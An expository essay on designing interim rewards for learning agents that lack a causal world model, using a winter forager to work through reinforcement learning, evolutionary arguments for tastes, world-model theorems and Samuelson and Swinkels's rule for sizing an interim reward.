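# Designing interim rewards for agents that lack a causal model of their world

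## Rewards, terminal goals and causal knowledge

Reward design is the choice of what a learning agent finds rewarding. An agent is anything that chooses actions and learns from the results, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its designer is whoever or whatever shapes it, such as an engineer for a robot or natural selection for an animal. The terminal goal is the final result that the designer shapes the agent to achieve, such as survival or offspring. The designer can reward only that result, or can add interim rewards for things that tend to lead to it, such as eating. Economists took up the subject to explain why people care about food, warmth or prestige as well as children. Computer scientists took it up because a program that learns from reward learns whatever the reward happens to favour.

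A small forager lives in a valley with a stream, berry thickets and a hawk. It burns energy every hour, and it dies if its energy runs out or the hawk catches it. It has to survive one 90-day winter. It begins life knowing nothing about this valley, so it has to find out where the berries are by moving around and noticing what follows.

### How the forager learns

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, describes the forager's life as a loop. At each step the forager is in a state, which consists of its position, its energy level and whether the hawk is overhead. It takes an action, such as walking upstream or eating. The world then moves to a new state and the forager receives a number, the reward, which is positive for something good, negative for something bad and zero when nothing notable happens. The forager's policy is the rule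 that assigns an action to each state, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the simplest forms of reinforcement learning to an old idea in animal psychology, that an animal becomes more inclined to repeat an action when a satisfactory state of affairs follows it.

A forager that cared only about the next reward would never leave a poor thicket for a rich one an hour away. The usual remedy is to have it maximise a total over time, in which later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this discounted return, counted from step t, as

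G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + γ³ r_{t+3} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it looks no further than the immediate reward. Murphy also gives a reading of γ that suits an animal: it is as if the agent faced a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that everything stops. On that reading γ = 0.95 fits an agent that expects to last about 20 steps.

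The number matters a good deal when reward is sparse, that is, when it arrives rarely. Suppose the forager gets a single point for being alive at the end of winter and nothing before then, and that one step is one day. On the first morning that point is worth about 0.40 if γ is 0.99, and about 0.01 if γ is 0.95. The sum stops when the forager reaches an end state, which here means death or the last day of winter. (Textbooks call this a "terminal state", an unlucky name, since it has nothing to do with the terminal goal.)

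The forager cannot know its future return, but it can estimate it. A value function V(s) is an estimate of the return that the agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps to its policy. A common way to learn one is to correct the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the state the forager has just reached, and η is the learning rate, which scales the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between what the forager found (the reward plus the discounted value of s′) and what it had expected.

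Suppose the forager walks from the stream to a thicket, eats there for a reward of 1, and the trip ends. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 0.5, and let every value start at zero. On the first trip the value of the thicket rises to 0.5. The value of the stream stays at zero, because the forager left the stream before it had learned anything about the thicket. On the second trip the value of the stream rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5, and the value of the thicket rises to 0.75. After many trips the thicket settles near 1 and the stream near 0.9, so the forager now heads for the stream even though it has never received a reward there.

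### Primary and secondary reward

Psychologists would call the stream a secondary reward. A primary reward, such as food for a hungry animal or water for a thirsty one, is rewarding from birth. A secondary reward becomes rewarding through learning, when it repeatedly comes before a primary reward or another secondary one. In the type of program Barto describes, a rise in predicted return acts as a reward, so the program can learn before the final outcome.

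In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) class food among the things people want as ends in themselves, and money as the most salient example of a thing people want as a means. They add that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham put wealth on a list of simple pleasures but defended its inclusion by pointing to what money can buy.

One way to tell a primary reward from a secondary one is to stop the secondary reward from leading to the primary one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a secondary reward loses its force unless the primary reward it predicts keeps following it. A banknote soon stops being attractive if no shop will accept it, whereas sugar still tastes sweet to someone whose doctor has forbidden it.

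Interim rewards belong on the primary side of this distinction. The designer rewards eating only as a means to survival, but the forager built with that reward treats eating as an end. It needs no further reason to want berries, and it will keep wanting them even after learning that they no longer help it survive.

### Fitness, reward and learned value

Fitness, reward and learned value can each be taken as a measure of how well the agent is doing, and conflating them causes much confusion. Fitness is the designer's score for the agent's whole lifetime. Reward is the signal the agent learns from at each step. Learned value is the agent's estimate of future reward.

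*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulated forager with a fitness score, a reward and learned values. The forager lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and it can move, eat and drink. When it is thirsty, its attempts to eat fail. Its fitness goes up by one for each time step when it is not hungry, and drinking itself adds none. Its reward consists of four numbers that the researchers choose, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Its learned values are estimates, formed during its life, of what each action is worth in each square and each condition of hunger and thirst. The researchers can make the reward a copy of the fitness score, or they can search for the reward numbers that produce the highest fitness.

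Reward and learned value also suit different kinds of fact. In every run of the simulation, there is food and water, and thirst blocks eating, but the corners that hold the food and water change from one lifetime to the next. Singh and colleagues propose that a good reward function will capture what stays the same across environments, while the agent's learned values will capture what is true of its own environment. Barto applies the same idea to animals. If food tends to grow in places with certain fixed features, selection may favour animals that find those features attractive, but it will not produce a liking for a particular spot unless that spot has fed generation after generation. In the winter valley, then, it makes sense to build in sweetness as a reward and let the forager learn where the thicket is.

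Barto follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz in separating rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which neurons produce. The berry is a reward, but the signal arises inside the animal, and its strength depends on the animal's condition as well as on the berry. Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually obscure this by showing the reward as coming from the environment, which suggests that the berry delivers the signal. A designer of rewards works on the internal mechanism that turns berries, hunger and hawks into a single number.

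### What a causal model adds

A value function summarizes which events have tended to follow which, while a causal model represents what the agent's actions cause, including in circumstances the agent has not met. The difference shows when the forager acts on a regularity it has observed but never tested through its own actions. It is hardly noticeable while the forager repeats familiar actions in familiar places, because its own trials have already tested what those actions do.

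Suppose the berries are hidden under leaves, and small birds flock to bushes that bear fruit. The forager has searched 200 bushes. Of the 100 with birds on them, 90 had berries; of the 100 without birds, 10 did. The forager now has the energy for only one more search. It is standing beside a bush with no birds. It can give a call that draws birds to this bush and then search it, or it can walk to a bush that is out of sight behind the ridge and search that one.

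Judging by the correlation, the forager should call the birds, because bushes with birds had berries 90% of the time, compared with 50% for bushes in general. A forager with a causal model knows that the birds come for the berries and do not produce them. Birds that come because of a call are not evidence of berries, so the chance of berries at this bush remains 10%, and the forager should walk. Both sets of beliefs fit all 200 past searches equally well and differ only in their implications for calling, which the forager has never tried.

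It would learn the truth after a dozen failed attempts at calling, if it survived them, but each failure uses up a day's energy and some mistakes are fatal. The causal model is also more reliable when the world changes. If a disease kills the birds, a forager that relies on the correlation will give every bush in the valley a 10% chance and may stop searching, while one that understands why the birds came will see that their absence is no longer evidence about the bushes.

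Some reinforcement-learning programs learn a model of their world that predicts the next state for each state and action, and use it to plan. Murphy contrasts them with programs that learn only values or policies, which may need a great many interactions to find a good policy. But a learned model can be little more than a table of past regularities. It is causal to the extent that it correctly predicts the results of actions the agent has not yet taken.

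### Survival and reproduction

The two most common terminal goals for an animal-like agent, survival and reproduction, overlap but are not the same. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) model how selection shapes desires and combine the two goals by counting an agent as successful if it survives long enough to reproduce. Rayo and Robson instead define fitness as the number of offspring, adjusted for quality.

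The choice of terminal goal changes what counts as good behaviour. Suppose a forager has a 95% chance of surviving the season if it stays in its burrow, where it will meet no mate. If it crosses the ridge, it has a 70% chance of surviving and will raise two young if it does. A designer who wants the forager to survive would prefer that it stay, while one who wants it to have offspring would prefer that it cross, because crossing yields 1.4 young on average and staying yields none.

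Survival and reproduction also differ in the feedback the forager gets. It experiences its own survival, although it cannot learn from its own death. Whether its young reproduce may depend on events after it dies, and it can receive no signal about those. Engineers can pick a different terminal goal, such as time without hunger, which is how the simulated forager on its grid is scored.

### The design problem

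Natural selection is a designer only by analogy. Rayo and Robson explain the analogy this way. Animals inherit their desires, and those whose desires lead to more offspring come to dominate the population. After enough generations, the animals' desires look as if someone with long experience of the world had chosen them. Calling natural selection a designer is harmless as long as the claim can be restated in these terms.

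In their model, fitness depends on the agent's action, x, and on a condition of the world, σ, that nobody observes directly. The designer has one clue about σ, written s, which represents what has held constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The agent has another clue, t, which is local: where the prey is today, how strong it looks, what else there is to eat. The designer moves first and chooses the agent's utility function, the economist's name for what the agent finds rewarding and by how much. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, given t. This is a principal–agent problem, like that of an owner who hires a manager, except that the designer has no way to communicate its information to the agent, and the two have no conflict of interest over it.

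Rayo and Robson consider two ways around this problem and find both unrealistic. First, if the agent were born knowing s, the designer could make it value only offspring and leave the rest to its judgement. But people are not born knowing that a mate's immune system matters to their children's health. They do seem to like the smell of mates with a compatible immune system, so the information is built into their preferences. Second, the designer could reward exactly the right action for every possible local situation. This would require an immense built-in list and would make the agent an automaton with no use for its own inferences.

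Samuelson and Swinkels explain why selection can adjust a taste much more easily than it can install a fact. Some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection favours those whose choices turn out best, however long the chain of causes from carrots to descendants. To build in knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body, and how those effects bear on reproduction, mutation would have to search a vastly larger space. They compare a basic grammar, which fits in a couple of dozen pages, with a summary of current knowledge of nutrition, which would run to thousands. The agent could not work it out alone either, since no parent has enough births to learn which nutrients produce healthy babies. They suggest that moths fly toward light for a similar reason. A moth cannot assess the benefits of meeting other moths, but an attraction to light leads it to meet them anyway.

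The designer of the winter forager is in the same position. It can make sweetness pleasant, an empty stomach unpleasant and the hawk's shadow frightening. It can also reward the forager for moving toward states that a potential function rates as promising. It cannot explain any of this to the forager, and the rewards still apply when the forager's own judgement would have been better. If a forager with plenty of fat crosses open ground under the hawk because berries taste good, the interim reward has caused a distortion, meaning a change in behaviour that lowers success at the terminal goal.

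## Deciding whether a reward for survival alone is enough

An interim reward can cause a distortion, so a designer needs a reason to add one. The simplest alternative is to reward the forager only for being alive at the end of winter. The advantage of this reward is that it cannot favour anything except survival. But the forager has to learn from it within a single life, which requires some successes, mistakes it can survive and enough trials to tell good choices from lucky ones.

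### Reaching the goal by chance

Suppose the only food that will last the winter lies in a hollow tree, and the forager has to make ten correct choices in a row to reach it, with four actions available each time. A forager that has learned nothing chooses at random. Its chance of getting all ten right is (1/4)^10, or 1 in 1,048,576. With one attempt a day for 90 days, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 1 in 11,650. An attempt with nine correct choices earns the same reward as an attempt with none, so the forager cannot tell that it is getting closer.

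A single success would not be enough either, because value spreads back only one state per success, as it did from the thicket to the stream. The first state in the sequence therefore has no value until the tenth success.

Now suppose the designer rewards each correct choice, and a mistake sends the forager back to the start. Each step has three wrong actions, and the forager tries 1.5 of them on average before finding the right one, so it learns the whole route after about 15 failed attempts. *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse reward as an obstacle both to machine learning and to using reinforcement learning as a model of animals.

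The one-in-a-million figure holds only if exactly one route leads to the food. If 1,000 of the million or so possible sequences worked, the odds would be about 1 in 1,000. In a mild valley, most foragers might survive the winter whatever they did. A forager would then learn very little from its survival about which of its choices had helped.

### Learning from death

If the hawk catches the forager on open ground, any correction to the forager's value estimates comes too late to change its behavior. Natural selection still works against crossing open ground, because foragers that cross it leave fewer young.

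Computer games hide the problem because, as Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a program that loses an Atari game gets to play again, so it has little reason to be careful. It can learn from thousands of deaths, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may not get a second attempt. Leike concludes that an agent has to avoid some mistakes without having seen an example, and says that humans do this through reflexes and what society teaches them.

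Most mathematical guarantees about learning assume that the agent can recover from any error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that faces this choice with no prior knowledge can only guess. An animal whose ancestors faced it for many generations may inherit an aversion to the fatal action.

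Thorough exploration makes the danger worse. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to eventually act optimally in any world a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected action has become the best one. The paper proves that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action gives nearly maximal reward forever.

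The definition of optimal performance compares the agent with the best policy available from its present position, so, oddly, an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing could get it out. The forager faces a less extreme situation than the theorem's, since it has only one winter to live through and one kind of valley to cope with. But it still needs a way to rule out dangerous actions without trying them.

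An interim reward, such as a built-in fear of the hawk's shadow, can guide an agent that lacks a causal model of its world, and so can a mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The agent must be able to judge how closely a new state resembles states it already knows. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and abstains from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar, but this agent starts with a policy that already works in familiar conditions. A solitary forager newly arrived in the valley has neither a mentor nor a working policy.

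Some dangers produce warning signs before they kill. Samuelson and Swinkels expect selection to favour an inborn fear of snakes over an inborn fear of mushrooms, because a bad mushroom usually makes the eater ill before it kills anyone.

### Two foods

Survival is also a noisy signal. Suppose the valley has two foods, red berries and black berries. A forager that eats red berries all winter has a 97% chance of surviving, and one that eats black berries has a 95% chance. The difference is large by evolutionary standards, but a learner that sees only who lived and who died needs many trials to detect it. The usual approximation for the number of trials of each food is

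n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of seeing a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.97 and 0.95 the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 trials of each food.

Each trial takes a whole winter, so the comparison would take 3,000 winters. A forager that alternated between the foods would face a 4% risk of death each winter and would last 25 winters on average, even if it never aged. Its own record would not help either. A forager that is still alive has survived every winter on both foods, so the survival rate in its record is 100% for each.

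A population can come to favor the safer berry through survival alone, even though an individual cannot. Suppose some foragers are born preferring red berries and the rest black. Each generation lives through one winter, which 97% of red-eaters and 95% of black-eaters survive, and all survivors leave the same number of young, who inherit their preference. The ratio of red-eaters to black-eaters then grows by a factor of 0.97/0.95, or about 2%, every winter. If red-eaters start as 1% of the population, they pass 99% after about 440 winters.

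Energy gives the individual much faster feedback. Suppose red berries yield 11 units of energy per meal on average and black berries yield 10, with a standard deviation of 2 for each. The same standards of evidence now require about 63 meals of each food. At six meals a day, the forager would learn which berry yields more energy in three weeks, without risking death.

Rewarding energy works as a shortcut only if energy is the reason that foragers who eat red berries survive more often. If black berries contained more energy but also a slow poison, a forager rewarded for energy would quickly and confidently learn to prefer the worse food. Either the designer must know that energy and survival go together, or selection must have established it.

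### Robson's small-sample argument

The economist Arthur Robson used this kind of calculation to explain why people want food and not only children. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), he argues that although selection rewards offspring, each individual has too few to judge its choices by counting the offspring that follow from each. An individual that relied on that count would sometimes settle on the worse option by bad luck. If it has inherited the right valuation of consumption, it can judge by how much it consumes instead, which gives it far more observations. Robson describes such a utility function as replacing the experience of one individual with that of many.

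Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) gives a formal version. An individual chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs it does not know. If its utility function matches the rate at which consumption produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb leads it to the best option without any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves that, conversely, any rule that finds the best option whatever the payoffs must behave as if it contained that same utility function.

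Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, one time in three. If it tried each option ten times, it would still commit to B about 6% of the time, and it would have had about 30 offspring by then.

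An individual born preferring A averages 1.67 offspring from its final choice, compared with 1.56 for one that experiments. If this advantage compounds, the first type has about twice as many descendants after ten generations.

Sandbrink and colleagues tested a related idea in simulation. In each lifetime of 100 steps, their agent chose repeatedly among ten options. One part began each lifetime with no knowledge and learned from reward. The other part, trained over 500,000 lifetimes, pushed the agent toward certain actions without access to its rewards. When the same option was by far the best in every lifetime, the combined agent earned about 1,000 points per lifetime. An agent that used a standard bonus for little-tried options earned 908, and one that chose at random half the time earned 533. Because no option was fatal, the experiment tested the speed of learning but not its dangers.

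### Aiming at fitness itself

Perhaps the trouble is that the forager only reacts to rewards. A reasoning agent could aim directly at reproductive success and choose whatever it thought would increase it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, considers this possibility in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (Read the Sequences). He asks why humans want sex, sugar and status instead of caring only about inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how widely a person's genes spread through their own offspring and those of their relatives.

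Yudkowsky's first answer is that the agent would not know what increases its fitness. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently begun to understand everything that contributes to it, such as returning favours and sending costly signals of quality. An agent that tried to maximise its fitness without this knowledge would do badly. It might skip meals, neglect friendships or ignore an insult because it saw no connection between these things and having descendants.

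The second answer is that selection built in tastes rather than facts because learning from reward evolved millions of years before abstract reasoning. Early brains could not foresee that a child who eats fat now will survive the winter, but they could register that fat tasted good. When reasoning evolved, using it to get these existing rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them with a single goal.

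Turner (2022) suggests another obstacle in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. A brain learns its concept of death during life, and the concept probably does not form in a predictable place, so genes cannot easily attach fear to it. This argument is not conclusive, because genes might encode a few typical examples of a thing and attach a reaction to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly.

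Yudkowsky also concedes that an animal with no separate drive to eat would not starve, as long as it valued reproduction and knew that starving would prevent it. Similarly, an agent that knows unplanned investigation is often useful will investigate without a separate drive for curiosity. On this account, drives make up for missing knowledge, and an agent with that knowledge could do without them.

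### Agents that learn a good model

The case against interim rewards starts from that concession. On this view, if an agent can learn a good causal model, the designer should reward survival alone and let the agent work out that it needs to eat. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, rewarding only the outcome is indeed best when the agent fully understands the world. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about when an agent must have learned such a causal model.

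*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) represents the world as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The world may then change through an intervention on a variable, such as removing all birds, or through a random mixture of interventions. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, and that the best decision depends on the state of the world.

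Under these assumptions, if an agent always adapts optimally, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct every causal relation that affects the payoff, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a bush with berries provides 1 unit of energy and searching a bush uses 0.2. An observer tells the forager that, with probability q, something has stripped every bush bare. Searching is worthwhile when (1 − q)p is greater than 0.2, where p is the chance of berries in normal times. If an optimal forager stops searching when q passes 0.6, then p must be 0.5. Richens and Everitt apply the same method to whole networks.

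They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find a good policy for any payoff that depends on the model's variables. This supports rewarding survival alone, because a model of the valley would be as useful for surviving as for eating.

But neither result shows that a survival reward would lead the forager to learn the model. The first theorem assumes an agent that already adapts well and shows what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt caution that training with a simple reward may not be enough, since no agent can learn a model that its experience does not determine. The forager, for instance, cannot tell from its 200 searches whether calling birds brings berries.

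The theorem also doesn't cover agents that change their surroundings, such as a forager that strips a bush. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to these agents.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its world. Their agent receives instructions such as "reach the stream, then the thicket", and the number of steps in the longest instruction it can handle is its depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The world has a finite number of states, its rules never change, the agent sees its state exactly, and it can get from any state to any other. The theorem is that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action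 in a given state leads to a given next state, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and within about 0.03 for depth 501. The method again relies on forced choices. An observer might ask the forager to shake a branch 100 times and to commit in advance to getting either at most k berries or more than k. If a competent forager switches its commitment at about k = 30, the chance of a berry per shake is about 0.3. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model.

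Two of the theorem's conditions do not fit the forager. One requires every state to remain reachable from every other, which rules out death. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might need a model because they risk death and so cannot make repeated attempts. That would explain why a model is useful to an animal, but not how the animal could survive long enough to learn one. The agent in their experiment learned by wandering randomly through a world of 20 states, none of them fatal.

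The other condition is competence at many goals, and the forager has only one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information the best policy for a single reward function contains about the world. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, it contains n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 36 states and 4 actions that is 72 bits, while a full description of such a world takes 5,040 separate probabilities. The forager could therefore behave perfectly and still have learned very little about the valley. The figure is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states, so adding interim rewards would not force the forager to learn a fuller model.

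Later work has relaxed other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. For fully observed worlds, both papers still require every state to remain reachable. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions that its goals never test.

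Even a perfect causal model may not be enough, because the agent also has to plan with it. Robson gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer. A chess program has a complete model of its world because it can compute the exact result of every move. But if each position offers 30 moves, looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences, and most games are much longer. The program therefore looks a limited distance ahead and scores the resulting position by the pieces left and where they stand. These scores serve as interim rewards.

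### A checklist for the designer

1. Does the agent already know what its actions cause, including in conditions it has not met, and can it plan from that knowledge to the terminal goal? If so, reward the terminal goal alone. Interim rewards can only distort its choices.
2. If it has to learn, how often will it reach the goal by chance in the time it has? Where the answer is "almost never", it needs feedback along the way.
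3. How many trials would it take to tell the important options apart by their effect on survival? If that is more than a lifetime allows, look for something the agent can sense sooner and that reliably goes with survival.
4. Which mistakes would kill or disable the agent the first time? It needs a built-in aversion to these, a mentor, or somewhere to practise where death is not final.

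## Setting the size of an interim reward

A designer who rewards the forager for eating must also decide how large the reward should be. The forager will leave food it needs if the reward is too small, and will cross open ground under the hawk for a single berry if it is too large. Two economic models lead to a rule in which the size depends on what the forager gets wrong about eating. This differs from the obvious rule of making the reward proportional to how much eating helps the forager survive.

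### A single choice

Samuelson and Swinkels reduce the problem to one decision. An agent comes across an option, such as a chance to eat, and either accepts or rejects it. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and with probability q if it rejects, where success means living long enough to reproduce. The true advantage of accepting is

Δ = p − q

Both probabilities change from one occasion to the next. A bush may be full of berries one day and bare the next, or the hawk may move to a nearby perch. If p and q never changed, the designer could simply reward whichever action was better.

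The agent cannot observe p or q, so it estimates each probability from a noisy clue. The difference between the two estimates, δ, is the advantage it believes accepting has. The most important restriction is that the agent must use the same rule to interpret every clue. It cannot know from birth that its clues about bushes are reliable and its clues about staying at home are worthless. An agent that knew this and weighed each clue correctly would need no interim reward.

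The designer decides what the agent finds rewarding. Success brings a reward of 1 and failure brings 0. Accepting the option brings an extra reward, y, whatever happens afterwards, and this is the interim reward. If y is zero, the agent eats only because it believes that eating will help it survive. The agent accepts whenever

y + δ > 0

With y = 0.2, for example, the agent accepts any option it believes is less than 20 percentage points worse than the alternative. If y is negative, it turns down some options it believes are better.

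### The marginal case

Suppose the designer raises y from 0.20 to 0.21. This changes very few decisions. The forager was already accepting every option with δ above −0.20, and it still rejects every option with δ below −0.21. It changes its mind only about the options in between. If accepting those is better on average than rejecting them, the increase helps the forager, and if it is worse, the increase does harm. The designer should therefore stop at the point where the options that the forager is only just willing to accept are, on average, exactly as good as the alternative. This is Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1:

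E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of accepting across all occasions on which the agent is indifferent. The proposition assumes that the average true advantage does not fall as the agent's estimate rises. Selection can then find the best value of y through small adjustments.

The proposition also implies that adding no interim reward (y = 0) is best if and only if the agent is right on average when it is indifferent. With y = 0, the agent is indifferent when δ = 0. If the two options are equally good on average on those occasions, no change in y can help, and if they are not, some other y does better. The agent can be badly wrong the rest of the time. For example, a forager that thinks a bush is better by 0.6, when it is better by only 0.3, searches the bush anyway, so its mistake does no harm.

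One of Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical examples can be applied to the forager. The forager can see exactly how good a bush is, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Walking past the bush always succeeds with probability 1/3, but the forager does not know that. Its clue about walking past is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the true probability. The forager takes both clues at face value, so δ is p minus this random number.

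If y is zero and the forager is indifferent, its two clues are equal. In these cases p can still be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages 1/2, which is 1/6 more than the true value of walking past. The forager is being too reluctant. The same reasoning for any other estimate, d, gives

E{Δ | δ = d} = 1/6 + d/2

This is zero when d is −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. To check, suppose the bush seems worse than walking past by exactly 1/3, so that the random clue is p + 1/3. The clue cannot be more than 1, so p lies between 0 and 2/3 and averages 1/3, the same as walking past.

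With no interim reward, this forager succeeds 50% of the time. With y = 1/3 it succeeds 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a forager that knew the true value of walking past. The interim reward therefore recovers a little under half of the 5.6 percentage points the forager loses by not knowing that value. It cannot recover the rest because the forager still cannot tell which of its doubts are justified. With y = 1, which is three times too large, the forager accepts every bush it meets, and its success rate falls back to 50%.

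A better way of interpreting clues would not help by itself either. If the agent applies the same rule to both clues, and higher clues produce higher estimates, it will prefer whichever option has the higher clue. Without an interim reward, it succeeds 50% of the time under any such rule.

### Why the reward does not measure the action's worth

The best interim reward, y, corrects an error that the agent makes when it is close to indifferent about taking an action. Even a vital action needs no reward of its own if the agent already understands what the action is for. For example, an agent that enjoys sex and knows how courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship.

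The best y does not correct the agent's average error either. Suppose the true advantage averages a + bd when the agent's estimate is d. Proposition 1 then gives y = a/b. Let a be 0.1, let b be 0.5 and let the forager's estimate average 0.6. The true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the forager overestimates the value of eating by 0.2 on average. Correcting that error would take a y of −0.2, which discourages eating. But the best y is 0.1/0.5 = +0.2, because a forager that thinks eating is slightly worse than not eating is usually mistaken.

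The number b measures how strongly the agent's estimate is related to the truth. If b drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the best y rises from 0.2 to 1, which is enough to override any belief, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. People are unlikely to have good evidence that blinking or coughing is a bad idea, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this kind of override is why people can postpone blinking for only a few seconds and find it so hard to suppress a cough after swallowing water the wrong way.

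An agent can need correcting even if its estimates of both options are right on average. In another of the paper's examples, accepting and rejecting each succeed a quarter of the time on average, and the agent's estimates also average a quarter. The agent sees p exactly, and p is usually low but occasionally very high. Its estimate for rejecting varies at random between 0 and 1/2, so it always accepts when p is above 1/2 and is never indifferent about the best options. When it is indifferent, p averages only about 0.18, and the best y is a small penalty of about 0.06.

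The more dangerous of two actions can warrant the smaller penalty. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest ill, while each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise gives no warning. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it and has a 63% chance of being dead after 1,000 crossings, so the built-in fear has more to correct with snakes than with mushrooms.

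### The steak on the table

If an agent misjudges eating in different ways in two situations, a single y cannot correct both errors. Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this with a steak that the agent either has to hunt for or finds in front of it. A hunter can see much of how game and predators move around, so if it thinks today is a bad day to hunt, it is probably right. An agent that declines a steak in front of it may do so because food has been plentiful lately, which is a poorer reason, since famine can follow many good years. A reward large enough to make this agent eat the food it needs would also send the hunter out on bad days.

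Selection could add separate rewards, such as a taste for meat, a dislike of exertion and a fear of predators. But the ways of getting food change too quickly for selection to give each one its own reward. A simpler solution is to attach a further reward, z, to passing up food that the agent can see or smell, with a negative z acting as a penalty. The total incentive to eat is then y for a steak that the agent has to hunt and y − z for a steak in front of it.

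Suppose that going without steak succeeds half the time, and that the agent's clue about this is again a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows exactly how good accepting is. For the hunt, p is equally likely to be anything from 1/8 to 1, and for the steak at hand, anything from 3/8 to 3/4. Both average 9/16. Proposition 1 gives a push of 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak at hand, so y should be 1/8 and z should be −1/4. Eating steak is then mildly pleasant, and leaving one uneaten is unpleasant. The steak at hand needs the stronger push because its value varies less, so if the agent thinks that accepting is a bad idea, the worthless clue is more likely to be the reason than it is for the hunt.

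Economists call this choice-set dependence: how much someone enjoys a choice depends on what else was available. A salad is less appealing beside a grilling steak. People who have put out cashews before dinner may ask someone to take them away, even though nobody has to eat them. Samuelson and Swinkels contrast this with present bias, the usual explanation for self-control problems, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards. Present bias gives people no reason to avoid a temptation they are certain to resist, but choice-set dependence does because resisting is unpleasant. Someone might therefore avoid a steakhouse even if they knew they would order the salad.

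Their evidence here is mostly everyday experience, and the rule that an agent with worse information needs a stronger correction has exceptions. In one of their examples, the agent needs a correction when its information is better but not when it is worse. An interim reward can also backfire. A forager that dislikes leaving visible berries uneaten has a reason to avoid places where it would see them, even if it would have passed through safely.

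### Combining two sources of information

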